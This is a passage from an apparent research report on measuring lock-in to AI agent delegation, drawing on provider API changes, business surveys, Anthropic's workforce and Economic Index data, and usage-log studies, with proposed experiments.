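- **Going back to an earlier step.** Suppose the manager changes her forecast for donations from 8% to 5% and wants everything after it to follow. A developer could once edit the earlier message and send the conversation again. Since 9 November 2026, with Claude Fable 5.2, this returns an error if the conversation includes the model's later reasoning. The developer has to add a correction at the end or discard the reasoning.
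- **Making the model ask.** Developers could force a model to use a particular tool, such as one that puts a question to the user. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists this as unsupported, so they have to request it in the instructions and hope that the model complies.
- **Following the work.** Opus 5.5 writes short notes between tool calls, but applications no longer receive their text unless the developer changes a setting. A user who wants to step in halfway may see nothing to react to.

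None of these changes looks like an attempt to shut out alternatives. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people were editing conversations to extract the model's reasoning and train rival models on it. The resulting restriction also affects agents that shorten long conversations to save space, and Anthropic has built a replacement for that use.

OpenAI's retirements as a whole don't clearly favour agents, because it retires agent products too. Agent Builder, a product for designing agents, is due to shut down on 30 November 2026. On 23 July OpenAI shut down both a chat version and a coding-agent version of GPT-5, and it recommended the same general model as the replacement for both.

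OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* advises developers to use that interface for all new projects and describes it as suited to agent-like applications. It lists "an agentic loop by default" among the advantages, meaning the model can call several tools in a row within a single request. The older Chat Completions interface, which OpenAI described in March 2025 as its most widely adopted, remains available. OpenAI uses the label "legacy" for interfaces that no longer receive updates and that developers should expect to lose eventually. If it applied that label to Chat Completions, challengers would have early warning that the interface was likely to be withdrawn.

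A list of retirements doesn't show how much work they cause. A funder could measure this by paying a small team to maintain one simple augmentation tool and one simple agent on the same models, and to record the hours spent repairing each after every change. If the tool needed 60 hours a year and the agent 20, the 40-hour difference would be an estimate of how much extra work the providers' choices create for an alternative to agents. Two small programs wouldn't represent the whole market, but they would provide a record of hours worked, which download counts can't.

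### How much use comes from agents?

Providers know what share of their models' work comes from agents, but they seldom publish it. The nearest public figure comes from Honeycomb, a company that helps engineers find out why software is failing. It reported in July 2026 that agents make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month. Honeycomb's customers are software engineers, so the share is probably lower in most other kinds of work.

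The answer also depends heavily on whether use is measured in people or tokens. Suppose 90 people each ask a chatbot a question that uses 1,000 tokens, and 10 people each give an agent a job that uses 50,000. Agents then have 10% of the users but 85% of the tokens. The share of tokens matters more to a provider paying for data centres, while the share of users matters more to anyone asking what most people are used to.

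Either share would still measure dominance rather than how hard it is to leave. Providers could better estimate that difficulty by counting how many customers who delegate a kind of task to an agent also did it without one in the previous three months. A firm that still prepares some budgets by hand could probably go back to preparing all of them that way. If fewer customers did both while the use of agents held steady, lock-in would be increasing without any change in market share.

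### What developer tools do unless told otherwise

Software developers took up agents early, so the default settings of their tools may show what other professions will get later. Angular's command-line tool now includes an MCP server that lets an agent run tests and update old code. A developer has to start the server and connect an agent to it, so delegation is easy but not automatic. Anthropic has gone further with its coding agent, Claude Code, by extending an Auto mode for long-running tasks to more users, a change it announced alongside its Opus 4.8 model.

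Many people never change default settings, so a new default can alter habits quickly, but the company can also reverse it in the next update. Defaults are therefore an early sign of where products are going, but a poor measure of how hard it would be to turn back. They are easy to track. Every three months, a researcher could install the 20 most popular coding tools, ask each to make the same small repair, and record whether it edits files, runs commands or publishes the result without first getting a person's approval. The researcher could then compare the share of tools that act without approval from quarter to quarter.

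### Who can see what

Outsiders could collect several of these measurements now, while others would require the cooperation of companies.

| Measurement | Who can collect it |
|---|---|
| Whether MCP's maintainers remove old features once the notice runs out | Anyone |
| Share of public MCP servers that ask the user questions or supply screens | Anyone who can read code |
| Extra hours needed to keep an augmentation tool working | Anyone who maintains one |
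| What coding tools do before a person agrees | Anyone who installs them |
| Share of queries to a program that come from agents | The program's owner |
| Share of users, requests and tokens that belong to agents | AI providers |
| Customers who delegate a task but still sometimes do it without an agent | AI providers, for work done in their own products |

AI providers have little reason to publish figures that could help a challenger or worry a regulator. Makers of ordinary software may be more willing. If 20 makers of accounting, design and customer-support software each reported the share of activity that came from agents, a neutral body could publish the average without revealing any company's number. The average would miss work that never leaves the AI application, and software makers can't always tell an agent on a long job from a person asking one question. But it would cover several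 professions and could be collected without relying on companies that sell AI models.

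## Surveys and interviews: how deeply firms have built agents into their work

Software makers can count the requests that agents send, but only the firm that runs the agents knows how its jobs have changed. Clerks at a freight company might occasionally ask an agent to check an invoice. Or the company might have redesigned the work so that the agent checks every invoice and the clerks handle only disputes. The company is locked in only if the clerks who knew the freight rates have left and nobody can check an invoice by hand any more. Surveys mostly ask whether firms have agents, and sometimes whether they have redesigned work, so readers have to infer lock-in.

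### Having agents

The broadest official figures come from the US Census Bureau, which sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The share of businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% around the start of October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports averages across the six latest surveys of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with fewer than five.

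These figures cover every kind of AI, including voice recognition, and changes in the survey's wording make them hard to compare over time. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) points out that measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about any business function. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the questionnaire has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Any jump or dip in the following months could be due to the new name.

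The answer also depends on whether researchers count firms or people. For late 2025, TechInformed lists estimates that 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three could be right, since large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people, and many of their employees may not use it.

The best source on agents in particular is a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion said their employers were scaling agents, meaning they had moved past trials in at least one business function. That share was up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

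A firm counts towards that 40% even if only one department uses agents at scale. No more than about 12% of all respondents reported agents at scale in any single function, such as IT or marketing. Chatbots remain more widespread, with 47% scaling them across the whole organisation, compared with about 20% for agents.

McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits when executives worry about falling behind. The growth it reports at large firms therefore warrants more caution than the lack of growth at smaller ones, which does little to help its business.

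### More agents, same earnings

In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as the year before. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey by central bank and university economists of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found even less effect. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their own firm over three years.

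Many such firms could probably drop AI tomorrow and lose nothing. But a firm can get no net benefit from an agent and still find it hard to give up. The freight company could save $300,000 a year in wages, spend the same amount on agents and report no effect on earnings, even though its clerks are gone and it would need months to replace them. Flat earnings therefore make lock-in less likely without ruling it out.

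### Redesigning the work

McKinsey also asked whether organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI. Nearly three quarters of high performers had, up from 55% a year earlier, compared with a quarter of other respondents. McKinsey defines high performers as respondents who attribute at least 5% of earnings to AI and describe its value as significant. Only 92 of the 1,521 respondents whose organisations used AI met that definition, so the share across both groups is about 28%.

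McKinsey presents redesign as part of what distinguishes successful firms. Success could also lead to redesign, because a firm already making money from AI has more reason to reorganise around it. Redesign does not necessarily remove people from the work, since high performers were also more likely than others to have decided when a person must check a model's output.

Businesses' answers to the Census Bureau's supplementary questions on AI, collected between November 2025 and January 2026, suggest that most use was still shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, and that 66% used it only to augment tasks. The survey's "augment" is probably broader than this report's "augmentation tools", since an employee who lets a chatbot write a whole letter might also give that answer.

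Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment, and reductions were more common where firms used AI in more functions and had invested more in changing their operations. After accounting for those factors, Bonney and colleagues found no significant link between job losses and workers' own use of AI for particular tasks. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because a clerk who asks an AI system for help is still there to do the job without it, while a department that has reorganised may have let the clerk go.

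### Building software instead of buying it

In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because coding agents let them build it themselves. The share was 41% in technology and nearly half among high performers.

This could mean switching costs are falling. A firm often stays with a supplier because replacing its software would take a year of programming. If a coding agent can do most of that work in a week, the firm has much less reason to stay. A food bank could also have a budgeting tool built that is designed to challenge its manager's assumptions, even if no company sold one.

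The figure is weak evidence for this, though, because it counts purchases that firms decided not to make, and a firm that never bought a product doesn't have to switch away from it. It also counts a small feature as much as an accounting system. It would be better to ask how many firms had replaced a product they were already using, and how long it took.

Firms also have to maintain the software they build. One large law firm considered having AI build a board for tracking job applicants, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's interviews with its customers. Ready-made products cost $30 to $100 a month. The operations director dropped the plan because somebody would have had to maintain the board, and the recruiting manager was not a software engineer.

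If the firm had gone ahead, it would probably have relied on a coding agent for repairs. Coding agents can therefore make it easier for a firm to leave a software supplier but harder to stop using agents. The 32% who built their own software may have moved closer to being locked in to delegating work to agents.

### A sudden preference for human approval

VentureBeat, a technology news site that earns money from advertising and events, surveyed its readers and panel members in July and August 2026. It asked whether their organisations let agents make production changes, which are changes to software that is already in use, on the strength of automated tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a sharp turn within one month:

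| Respondents whose organisations deploy agents | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some changes without human review, or are building towards it | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |

The August survey had 140 respondents, and 16% of them worked at organisations without autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points around the 56%, and this sample wasn't random because people chose to take part. The July respondents were a separate group.

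Plumb argues that differences between the July and August respondents don't fully explain the shift, because support for unreviewed changes also fell from 88% to 61% among those with the final say on buying AI. But the share using OpenAI's tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% over the same month. Firms rarely adopt new software that fast, so the two groups may well have differed in ways that job titles don't capture.

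If the turn is real, one possible reason is that 61% of organisations that test agents before release had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

The 56% also combines practice with plans. In August, 32% of organisations with agents already let some low-risk changes through without review, while another 24% were working towards it. Firms can easily drop a plan, so if some of the 24% did so, it would show only that they had not yet committed themselves. It would be more informative if some of the 32% restored human review, because VentureBeat could then ask how long that had taken and directly measure how reversible delegation is.

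### What Anthropic's customers said

Interviews can show in more detail how work has changed. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews by company researchers at 58 firms that use its Claude models. The firms ranged from start-ups to century-old manufacturers, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that Anthropic chose them for variety and does not present them as representative. Anthropic sells the product being discussed, and a sample of its current customers would leave out any firm that had tried Claude and gone back to its old process. Those firms would have the most to say about how hard it is to leave.

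Huxiu reported that two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two had eliminated jobs through automation and laid people off. Nine had cut outside contracts for work such as software development, customer service and legal services, and one financial firm had dropped more than 100 overseas contractors.

Which of these a firm did affects how locked in it is. A company that ends a contract can sign a new one if the contractor is still in business, and the contractor's staff will still know how to do the work. A company that stops hiring keeps its experienced employees for now, but will have fewer people to replace them when they leave.

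When firms adopted the uses that interviewees valued most, they often reorganised jobs too. Some merged product management, design, programming and testing into a single role. At a construction company, a project manager used to phone every building site each morning and write a daily report for clients. An agent now does this, and the manager spends the time talking to clients about larger problems. He could probably start phoning again next week, so redesigned jobs aren't always hard to change back. The merged role would be harder to undo, because a firm would need to find a designer and a tester.

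The strongest sign of dependence came from six start-ups, which estimated that without AI they would need on average four times as many employees. A start-up with 10 people would have to hire 30 more, and it may never have had an older process to return to. The founders were guessing about a situation they have not faced, but the larger surveys have no estimates of what giving up AI would require.

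MIT IPC's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) draws on a three-year study of more than fifty firms, in fields such as healthcare, insurance and retail, through interviews and workshops. The firms commonly used AI to clear bottlenecks that kept workers from the tasks they valued most, or to combine the views of several kinds of expert so that one person could take on a project. Both uses can leave the person in charge. Google, which also sells AI, helped fund the study.

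### Six agent hours for every human hour

Anthropic has also studied its own workforce, using personnel records, data from its agents, calendars, Slack messages and interviews with 17 employees (Dominguez, 2026, *The Agent Workforce Kit*). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hours agents worked in interactive sessions first exceeded employees' hours in March and outnumbered them six to one by August 2026.

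The ratio overstates how much work has moved to agents if it counts the time they spend idle. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. If the six hours include that waiting, agents did only 1.2 hours of work for each hour an employee worked.

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck, based partly on how long it would take people to read everything their agents write. According to Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reading a week's output at their assumed speed of 250 words a minute would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

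A person can supervise an agent without reading every word it writes, but an engineer who approves work under these conditions is approving a great deal she hasn't seen. The company could still report that a person signs off on every change, but that approval would mean much less than it did two years ago.

Employees have responded with what the study calls meta-work, such as building dashboards or having one agent review another's output, which rose from 10% to 22% of their interactive sessions. This makes delegation harder to reverse, since people are getting better at managing agents while practising the underlying work less. It also makes the remaining human steps look like delays to remove. Hochstein objects that the study doesn't address whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't matter, an agent waiting an hour for a decision may do the company little harm.

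Anthropic is an unusual firm because it makes the agents it uses, its staff feel pressure to use Claude for everything, and it gains customers if its way of working looks like the future. Wilmers and colleagues suggest it could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. It could also be a poor guide to a freight company that pays full price for its agents and has no staff who can fix them.

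### What it would cost a firm to leave

None of these surveys measures what it would cost a firm to switch from agents back to people. A researcher could estimate this cost from a firm's own records by adding what the firm still owes on its contract for agents, what it would spend on hiring and training people, and how much more the work would then cost each year.

In an example with invented figures, an insurance office had 12 claims clerks and now has three. It pays $20,000 a month for AI agents and has 15 months left on the contract, so it owes $300,000 whether or not it uses them. Recruiting and training nine clerks at $25,000 each would cost $225,000, bringing the cost of giving up the agents today to $525,000. After that, paying the new clerks $60,000 each would come to $540,000 a year, which is $300,000 a year more than the agents cost.

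The contract looks like the largest barrier, but it shrinks every month and disappears after 15 months. The cost of rebuilding the team will last longer, and it will grow if the three remaining clerks leave. If the office lost those clerks, the last people who could do the work, a researcher who looked only at contracts could still conclude that it was becoming less locked in.

Contracts still matter because they determine when a challenger should make an offer. The terms to record are the length of the commitment, any minimum spending, the notice period, and whether the customer can take its instructions and records elsewhere. Private firms rarely disclose these terms, but many public bodies publish their contracts. A researcher could read 100 of them and count how many allow the buyer to leave within a year. The researcher could also note whether each contract covers general access to models,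 which could run an augmentation tool, or an agent that does one job.

Some indirect evidence suggests that many firms can still cut back on AI. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had led their organisations to limit their use of it. A firm that does this must either have another way to do the work or be willing to leave it undone. If prices rose and almost no firms cut back, that would be a worrying sign of lock-in.

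### Human approval steps removed

Researchers should first measure how many human approval steps a firm has removed. They would choose a process, such as paying an insurance claim, list the steps that needed a person's approval before the firm introduced agents, and check which remain. They might find that two of five steps are left, or that a person approves only 30% of payments before they go out. They should count legally required steps separately, because the firm can't choose to remove them.

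A count of approvals should include how long each one takes and how often the person says no. One company in Anthropic's interviews used an AI tool to help staff approve documents and hoped to double their speed. Some reviewers needed two minutes for a document, while others needed more than ten. The faster reviewers may have been better at the job, or they may have stopped reading. The company could find out by planting errors in a few documents and recording who caught them.

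Removing approval steps is an early warning of lock-in, since a firm usually has to trust an agent to act alone before it can do without the people who checked its work. But a firm that still employs someone who can judge the work can quickly restore a step, so removal alone does not show lock-in.

### Junior posts not filled

Whether such people will exist in ten years depends partly on how many beginners firms hire now. At Anthropic, junior employees fell from 21% of technical staff in early 2025 to 14%, and their share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. With the same decline, a company with 200 technical staff would have 28 juniors instead of 42. This shortfall of 14 is the indicator to measure. It does no harm today, but the shortage of experienced staff that follows will be slow to repair because nobody can train a senior engineer in six months.

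Firms also hire fewer people for reasons other than AI. Fortune (2026) describes a Gartner survey of 350 executives at large companies, many of which had cut their workforce whether or not they had adopted AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that human resources executives see the effects of AI more clearly in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, but also that employment grew by 10% over two years at firms that adopted enterprise AI. A useful measure would therefore compare junior hiring at firms that use agents heavily with junior hiring at similar firms that don't.

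Firms' forecasts are an unreliable guide to how AI will affect their workforce. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Firms seem to be better at predicting whether they will use AI. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), adoption in mid-2025 matched what businesses had planned at the start of that year.

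A firm can also fill its junior posts and still lose the training they used to provide. At one law firm in Anthropic's interviews, AI now writes first drafts of some documents that junior lawyers used to write from scratch. The juniors review and correct these drafts with senior lawyers so that they still develop judgement. Headcounts don't measure individual skill, so they can't show whether people can learn to judge a contract without having written one.

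### Time needed to return to the old process

The most direct measure of lock-in is how long a firm would need before it could do the same amount of work, equally well, without agents. That time depends heavily on how many experienced people are left. Suppose the insurance office needs 12 clerks, and one experienced clerk can train two newcomers in three months, after which the newcomers can train others.

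| Experienced clerks left | Months to get back to 12 |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 0 | nobody in the office can train the others |

Going from six clerks to one adds only six months to the time a return would take, so the danger seems to grow slowly until the last clerk leaves. The office then has to hire experts from elsewhere or work out the process again from old files. If every insurer has done the same, there may be few experts to hire. Researchers should therefore ask firms how many people could still do the work unaided and how soon they are likely to leave, as well as how long a return would take.

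A firm may also learn too late that it needs to return to its earlier way of working. Klarna, a payments company, cut its staff from 5,500 to 3,400 well before customer satisfaction fell, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Fired by AI Rehired by Reality* (2026). The estimate should include the months before such a problem appears, because experienced people find other jobs in the meantime.

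If the three clerks handled a quarter of the usual claims at the usual error rate in a trial week without agents, the office would know it needed nine more people like them. It could then estimate how long finding and training them would take.

The Census Bureau could collect a rougher version from many more firms. In its supplement, it already asks about training, workflow adjustments and new technology investments (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). It could also ask how many weeks a business would need to do its current work without AI. Many managers would guess, probably too low, since few have tried it. Trial weeks at a few dozen of the same businesses would show how far off the guesses were.

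## Usage logs and experiments: whether people's habits and skills are settling

A firm can cancel its AI agents in a day, but its employees will keep their work habits. If they are used to handing over every task before thinking about it, they may ignore an augmentation tool even if it is free. AI companies can look for such habits in logs of what people type. Lost skills are harder to detect because they show only when someone has to work without the system.

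### The first five conversations

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined 139,535 conversations by 7,955 users of a public chat service that ran on OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They looked only at the first message of each conversation and separated the user's request from its wording. In "Please help me write a letter to a donor", for example, the letter is the request and "Please help me" is the wording.

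The researchers used software to turn each request and its wording into lists of numbers, so that they could measure how much two texts differed. They counted a request or wording as new if it differed enough from everything the same user had written before. The 2,032 most regular users kept making new kinds of request at a steady rate but nearly stopped using new wordings. From fitted curves, the researchers estimated that the average user had made about four kinds of request in two wordings after five conversations, and about 14 kinds in three or four wordings after 20. Different users settled on different wordings, which suggests that they weren't all discovering one best way to ask.

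To measure the influence of first attempts, Zhu and colleagues chose 13 common words and phrases and checked whether each user had typed them in the first five conversations. Then they counted how often the same words turned up in the user's later conversations. These are some of the results, with the letter "b" as a comparison that has no meaning of its own:

| Word | Later use by people who used it early | Later use by people who did not | Ratio |
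|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 23% | 4% | 5.7 |
| "please" | 29% | 2.5% | 11.5 |
| "help" | 17% | 1% | 16.3 |
| "hi" | 21% | 0.4% | 49.4 |
| the letter "b" | 9.7% | 4.3% | 2.2 |

People who say "please" in early conversations may keep saying it simply because they are polite. Zhu and colleagues tried to account for this with a regression that gave each user a personal baseline, and the effect of early use remained large, with odds ratios from 13 to 242. But this kind of regression assumes that the baseline is unrelated to whether the person used the word early, and polite people are more likely to have done so. Some users had probably also tried ChatGPT elsewhere, so their first five conversations on this service may already have reflected old habits. The researchers make no causal claim. A company could test for a causal effect by randomly assigning newcomers to see different example messages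 and comparing how the groups write three months later.

### What made people change

Users' wording changed when they switched to a new model. After GPT-4 became available on the service in October 2023, 246 people who had had several conversations with GPT-3.5 went on to have several with GPT-4. Their last few messages to GPT-3.5 were worded almost identically, but their first messages to GPT-4 differed from those by about as much as a beginner's messages differ from each other. These users chose to try GPT-4, so they may have been more adventurous than the people who stayed with GPT-3.5.

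How much people varied their wording also depended on the task. People who wanted emotional support worded their messages quite differently from their other requests, while people who wanted ideas or plans mostly used their standard phrases.

Zhu and colleagues describe an "agency paradox", in which an interface that lets people type anything leads them to try fewer things. An empty text box has no menus to show users what else they could do, so they have to think of it themselves. Chat systems also give a usable answer to almost any message, so a manager who gets a mediocre summary may conclude that the system can do no better, when a different request would have produced a good one.

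This is a plausible explanation, but the study had no group using menus or buttons, so it can't show that the open box was the cause. The logs also contain no user ratings, so they don't show whether people who stopped exploring were stuck or had found that two ways of asking were enough. People whose early wording was more varied kept using the service longer, but keen users may be more likely both to experiment and to stay.

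Wording is also very different from delegation. The food bank manager could say "please" to an agent that writes her whole budget or to a tool that questions her figures. But the study's method would work for delegation too. A company whose product offers both could record how many of their first five tasks people handed over completely, and check whether that predicted how much they delegated six months later. If new models weaken habits of delegation as they weakened habits of wording, each major release would also give a challenger a chance to offer an alternative.

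### How Anthropic sorts conversations

The longest public record that bears on delegation itself is the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude. A Claude model reads a sample of conversations and assigns each to one of five types. Anthropic (2026) groups the first two as automation and the other three as augmentation:

- **Directive:** the manager asks for a finished donor letter and gets it with little back-and-forth.
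- **Feedback loop:** she has Claude write the letter, then tells it to make the tone warmer.
- **Task iteration:** she and Claude work on the letter together over several rounds.
- **Learning:** she asks how other charities thank their donors.
- **Validation:** she writes the letter herself and asks what is wrong with it.

These categories describe the form of an exchange, which is only loosely related to who does the thinking. Anthropic's example of automation is a request to translate a paragraph into French, which leaves Claude very little to decide. A user can also go through ten rounds of "task iteration", which counts as augmentation, while Claude writes every word and she only says what she dislikes. The index's augmentation category is therefore broader than the use of augmentation tools.

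The index covers chat on Claude.ai separately from programmatic use, in which other software sends requests through Anthropic's API:

| Data from | Chat: augmentation | Chat: automation | Programmatic use: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | no figure |
| August 2025 | about 47% | about 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | no figure | sharply lower |

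The August chat figures follow from the changes Anthropic reported for November. The 77% comes from Anthropic's September 2025 edition, and the 53% from the trade news site PPC Land. The rows don't add up to 100% because some conversations fit none of the types.

In chat, people delegated more during most of 2025 and then partly went back. If they had been locked in to delegation by August, the share of delegation should not have fallen within three months. But the users may have differed each time, and changes in Anthropic's products could have moved the figures even if preferences stayed the same.

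### When the product changes and the preference doesn't

Suppose people bring 100 tasks to a chat assistant and delegate 50 of them. The company then releases a separate coding agent, and 20 of the delegated tasks move there. Chat now has 80 tasks, 30 of them delegated, so the automated share of chat tasks falls from 50% to 37.5% even though people still delegate the same tasks.

Between August and November 2025, Claude.ai gained file creation, memory that lasts between conversations, and Skills, which let users customise how Claude carries out workflows. Anthropic thinks these features may have encouraged people to collaborate more with Claude. It also replaced the model that sorts conversations, and different models sort them somewhat differently. Anthropic calls the effect of such differences modest, but the changes they might explain are also small, at four or five percentage points.

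The February 2026 figures are even harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reports that coding was moving from chat, where people tended to work on it with Claude, to more automated use through the API, much of it by Claude Code. Yet the share of API use labeled as automation fell sharply. One likely reason is that Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, which the index labels separately. A request from the middle of a job, in which the agent reads a test result and tries again, may look like collaboration even if no person has been involved for an hour.

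Both series can also fall while delegation as a whole rises. In this invented example, half of the work is in chat by the end, down from 80%:

| | Tasks in chat | Delegated in chat | Tasks through agents | Delegated through agents | Delegated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 50% | 20 | 80% | 56% |
| After | 50 | 46% | 50 | 76% | 61% |

Delegation drops by four points in each product but rises by five points overall, because so much work has moved to the product where people delegate more. A funder who watched only the chat series could wrongly conclude that people were delegating less overall.

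The newest edition, Anthropic (2026), published in June, partly accounts for this by combining chat with Cowork, one of the company's agent products, but its main text gives no new overall split. In mid-November, the index's web page still listed the June edition as the latest. To be useful as a sign of lock-in, the series would have to follow the same people across all of Anthropic's products and count whole jobs instead of single requests.

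### The same blog post in two products

The June edition compares how people produce the same thing in different products. A typical conversation that leads to a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, while a typical session in Claude Code contains a single instruction from the user.

Claude rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on how much the user left to the AI's judgement. Ratings averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and were higher there for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same tasks, and the rest because they used Claude Code for different tasks. Claude Code users also choose the most capable models more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only conversations with Sonnet.

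The product may therefore shape how much people delegate, which would be encouraging for anyone building a different one. The figures can't establish this, because people who already want to hand over a blog post may open Claude Code for that reason. Anthropic could find out by comparing how people who use both products behave in each. Those who delegate in Claude Code and collaborate in chat on the same afternoon have kept the ability to work either way.

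The March edition has some evidence that people don't simply delegate more over time. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier worked with Claude over several rounds more often than newer users did, and handed over whole tasks less often. Anthropic had suggested a year before that experienced users might automate more. The experienced users' conversations also succeeded more often, by about 3 percentage points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, though Claude judged what counted as success.

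Longer-term Claude users delegate less than newer ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if using AI gradually made people delegate more. But the figures compare different people at one point in time. They leave out people who stopped using Claude, and early users may have preferred working closely with it from the start.

### Skills that people can't feel themselves losing

In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying Claude users, and it linked about 9,700 respondents to samples of their sessions. Sixty-eight percent said they learned more with AI, and this share was about the same among heavy and light delegators. Heavy delegators were more likely to say AI had made their skills more valuable.

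This result doesn't support the worry that delegation stops people learning, but it is weak evidence. Respondents assessed themselves, and some may have been learning to manage agents rather than to do the work. Anthropic acknowledges that the survey doesn't rule out skill erosion. The sample was also unusual, since about 30% of respondents worked in computing and only 12% were women, who delegated less than men in similar occupations.

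The index also estimates whether users could have done the task without AI, which comes closer to measuring dependence. In November 2025, Claude estimated that users could have managed 82% of software requests and 96% of requests about everyday life on their own. By February, it rated tasks in chat as slightly less feasible without AI. A steady fall in this measure might mean that people were losing skills, or only that they were attempting tasks they could never do alone. Claude's estimates are also uncertain because they rely on transcripts, in which someone who is capable but busy can look much like someone who couldn't do the task.

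A controlled experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers might test 525 bookkeepers and then randomly assign them to work for six months without AI, with an augmentation tool or with an agent. Afterwards, everyone would prepare a set of accounts unaided and check another set in which the researchers had planted ten errors. The researchers would need to score the two tasks separately, because a bookkeeper could become slow at preparing accounts and still notice when an agent gets them wrong. A firm that keeps its human approval steps depends mostly on its bookkeepers' ability to notice errors.

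The trial weeks suggested for firms would lack random assignment. If the heaviest users of agents did badly in a week without them, agents might have weakened their skills, or the weakest staff might have delegated the most from the start.

A null result is stronger evidence when the experiment is larger. With 175 people in each group, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which is three points on a test with a standard deviation of 10. With 20 people in each group, they would miss the same difference about 85% of the time, so finding no loss of skill would be weak evidence that there was none.

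### Habit or informed preference

Usage logs can look identical whether people delegate out of habit or from an informed preference. People with an informed preference have tried the alternatives and would change their minds if those improved enough, while people who delegate out of habit continue even when their original reasons no longer apply. The two groups would therefore respond differently to a change that ought to matter, such as a much better augmentation tool or a doubling of the agent's price. Habits of delegation would count as settled if most people kept delegating through several such changes, including on tasks they said they would rather do themselves. Neither the chat logs nor the Economic Index shows this pattern.

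Asking people which way of working they prefer is a poor substitute for usage logs and experiments. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) cites research in which the preferences users stated at the start of a session often differed from what they then did, and drifted over time. In Anthropic's survey, over half of respondents hoped for an economy in which people collaborate with AI on meaningful work or still have careers that matter, and just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Both hopes fit nearly any pattern of use, depending on what a person finds tedious.

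Researchers could learn more by giving people a real alternative and seeing what they do. Suppose they recruit 200 managers who delegate almost all their budgets to their AI agents. They train half of them on a good augmentation tool and require them to use it for a month. For the next three months, all 200 managers have free access to both the tool and their agents. If 40 of the trained managers use the tool for most budgets, compared with 10 of the others, about 30 in every hundred had been delegating because they had never properly tried anything else.

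The other 60 trained managers spent a month with the alternative, then chose to go back to delegating to their agents. The experiment gives no reason to think they chose badly, so a funder should not count them as locked in.

The timing of the comparison could still matter. A manager who tries the tool after four years of delegating may go back to her agent because she has forgotten how budgets work and finds the tool exhausting. Before the month begins, researchers could test how well each manager budgets without help. If the managers who returned to their agents were mostly those who had scored lowest, lost skill might be part of the explanation. The researchers could then offer some of them longer training to see whether their choice changed.

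## Legal texts: what kind of AI the rules assume

A law could end a manager's habit of delegating to AI by requiring her to do the work herself, but it could also make the habit harder to break. Suppose a charity regulator ordered every food bank to file the log that its AI agent kept while preparing the accounts. A manager who had prepared them with an augmentation tool would have no such log, so she would have to buy an agent or ask for an exemption. Requiring a trustee to approve the agent's accounts would preserve one human step but still assume that an agent had done the rest. Requiring a safety audit from every seller would burden small sellers more. If the audit cost $400,000, a company with 10,000 customers would spend $40 per customer, while a start-up with 100 customers would spend $4,000.

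Most real rules on AI are much less specific than these invented ones.

### A definition that fits every paradigm

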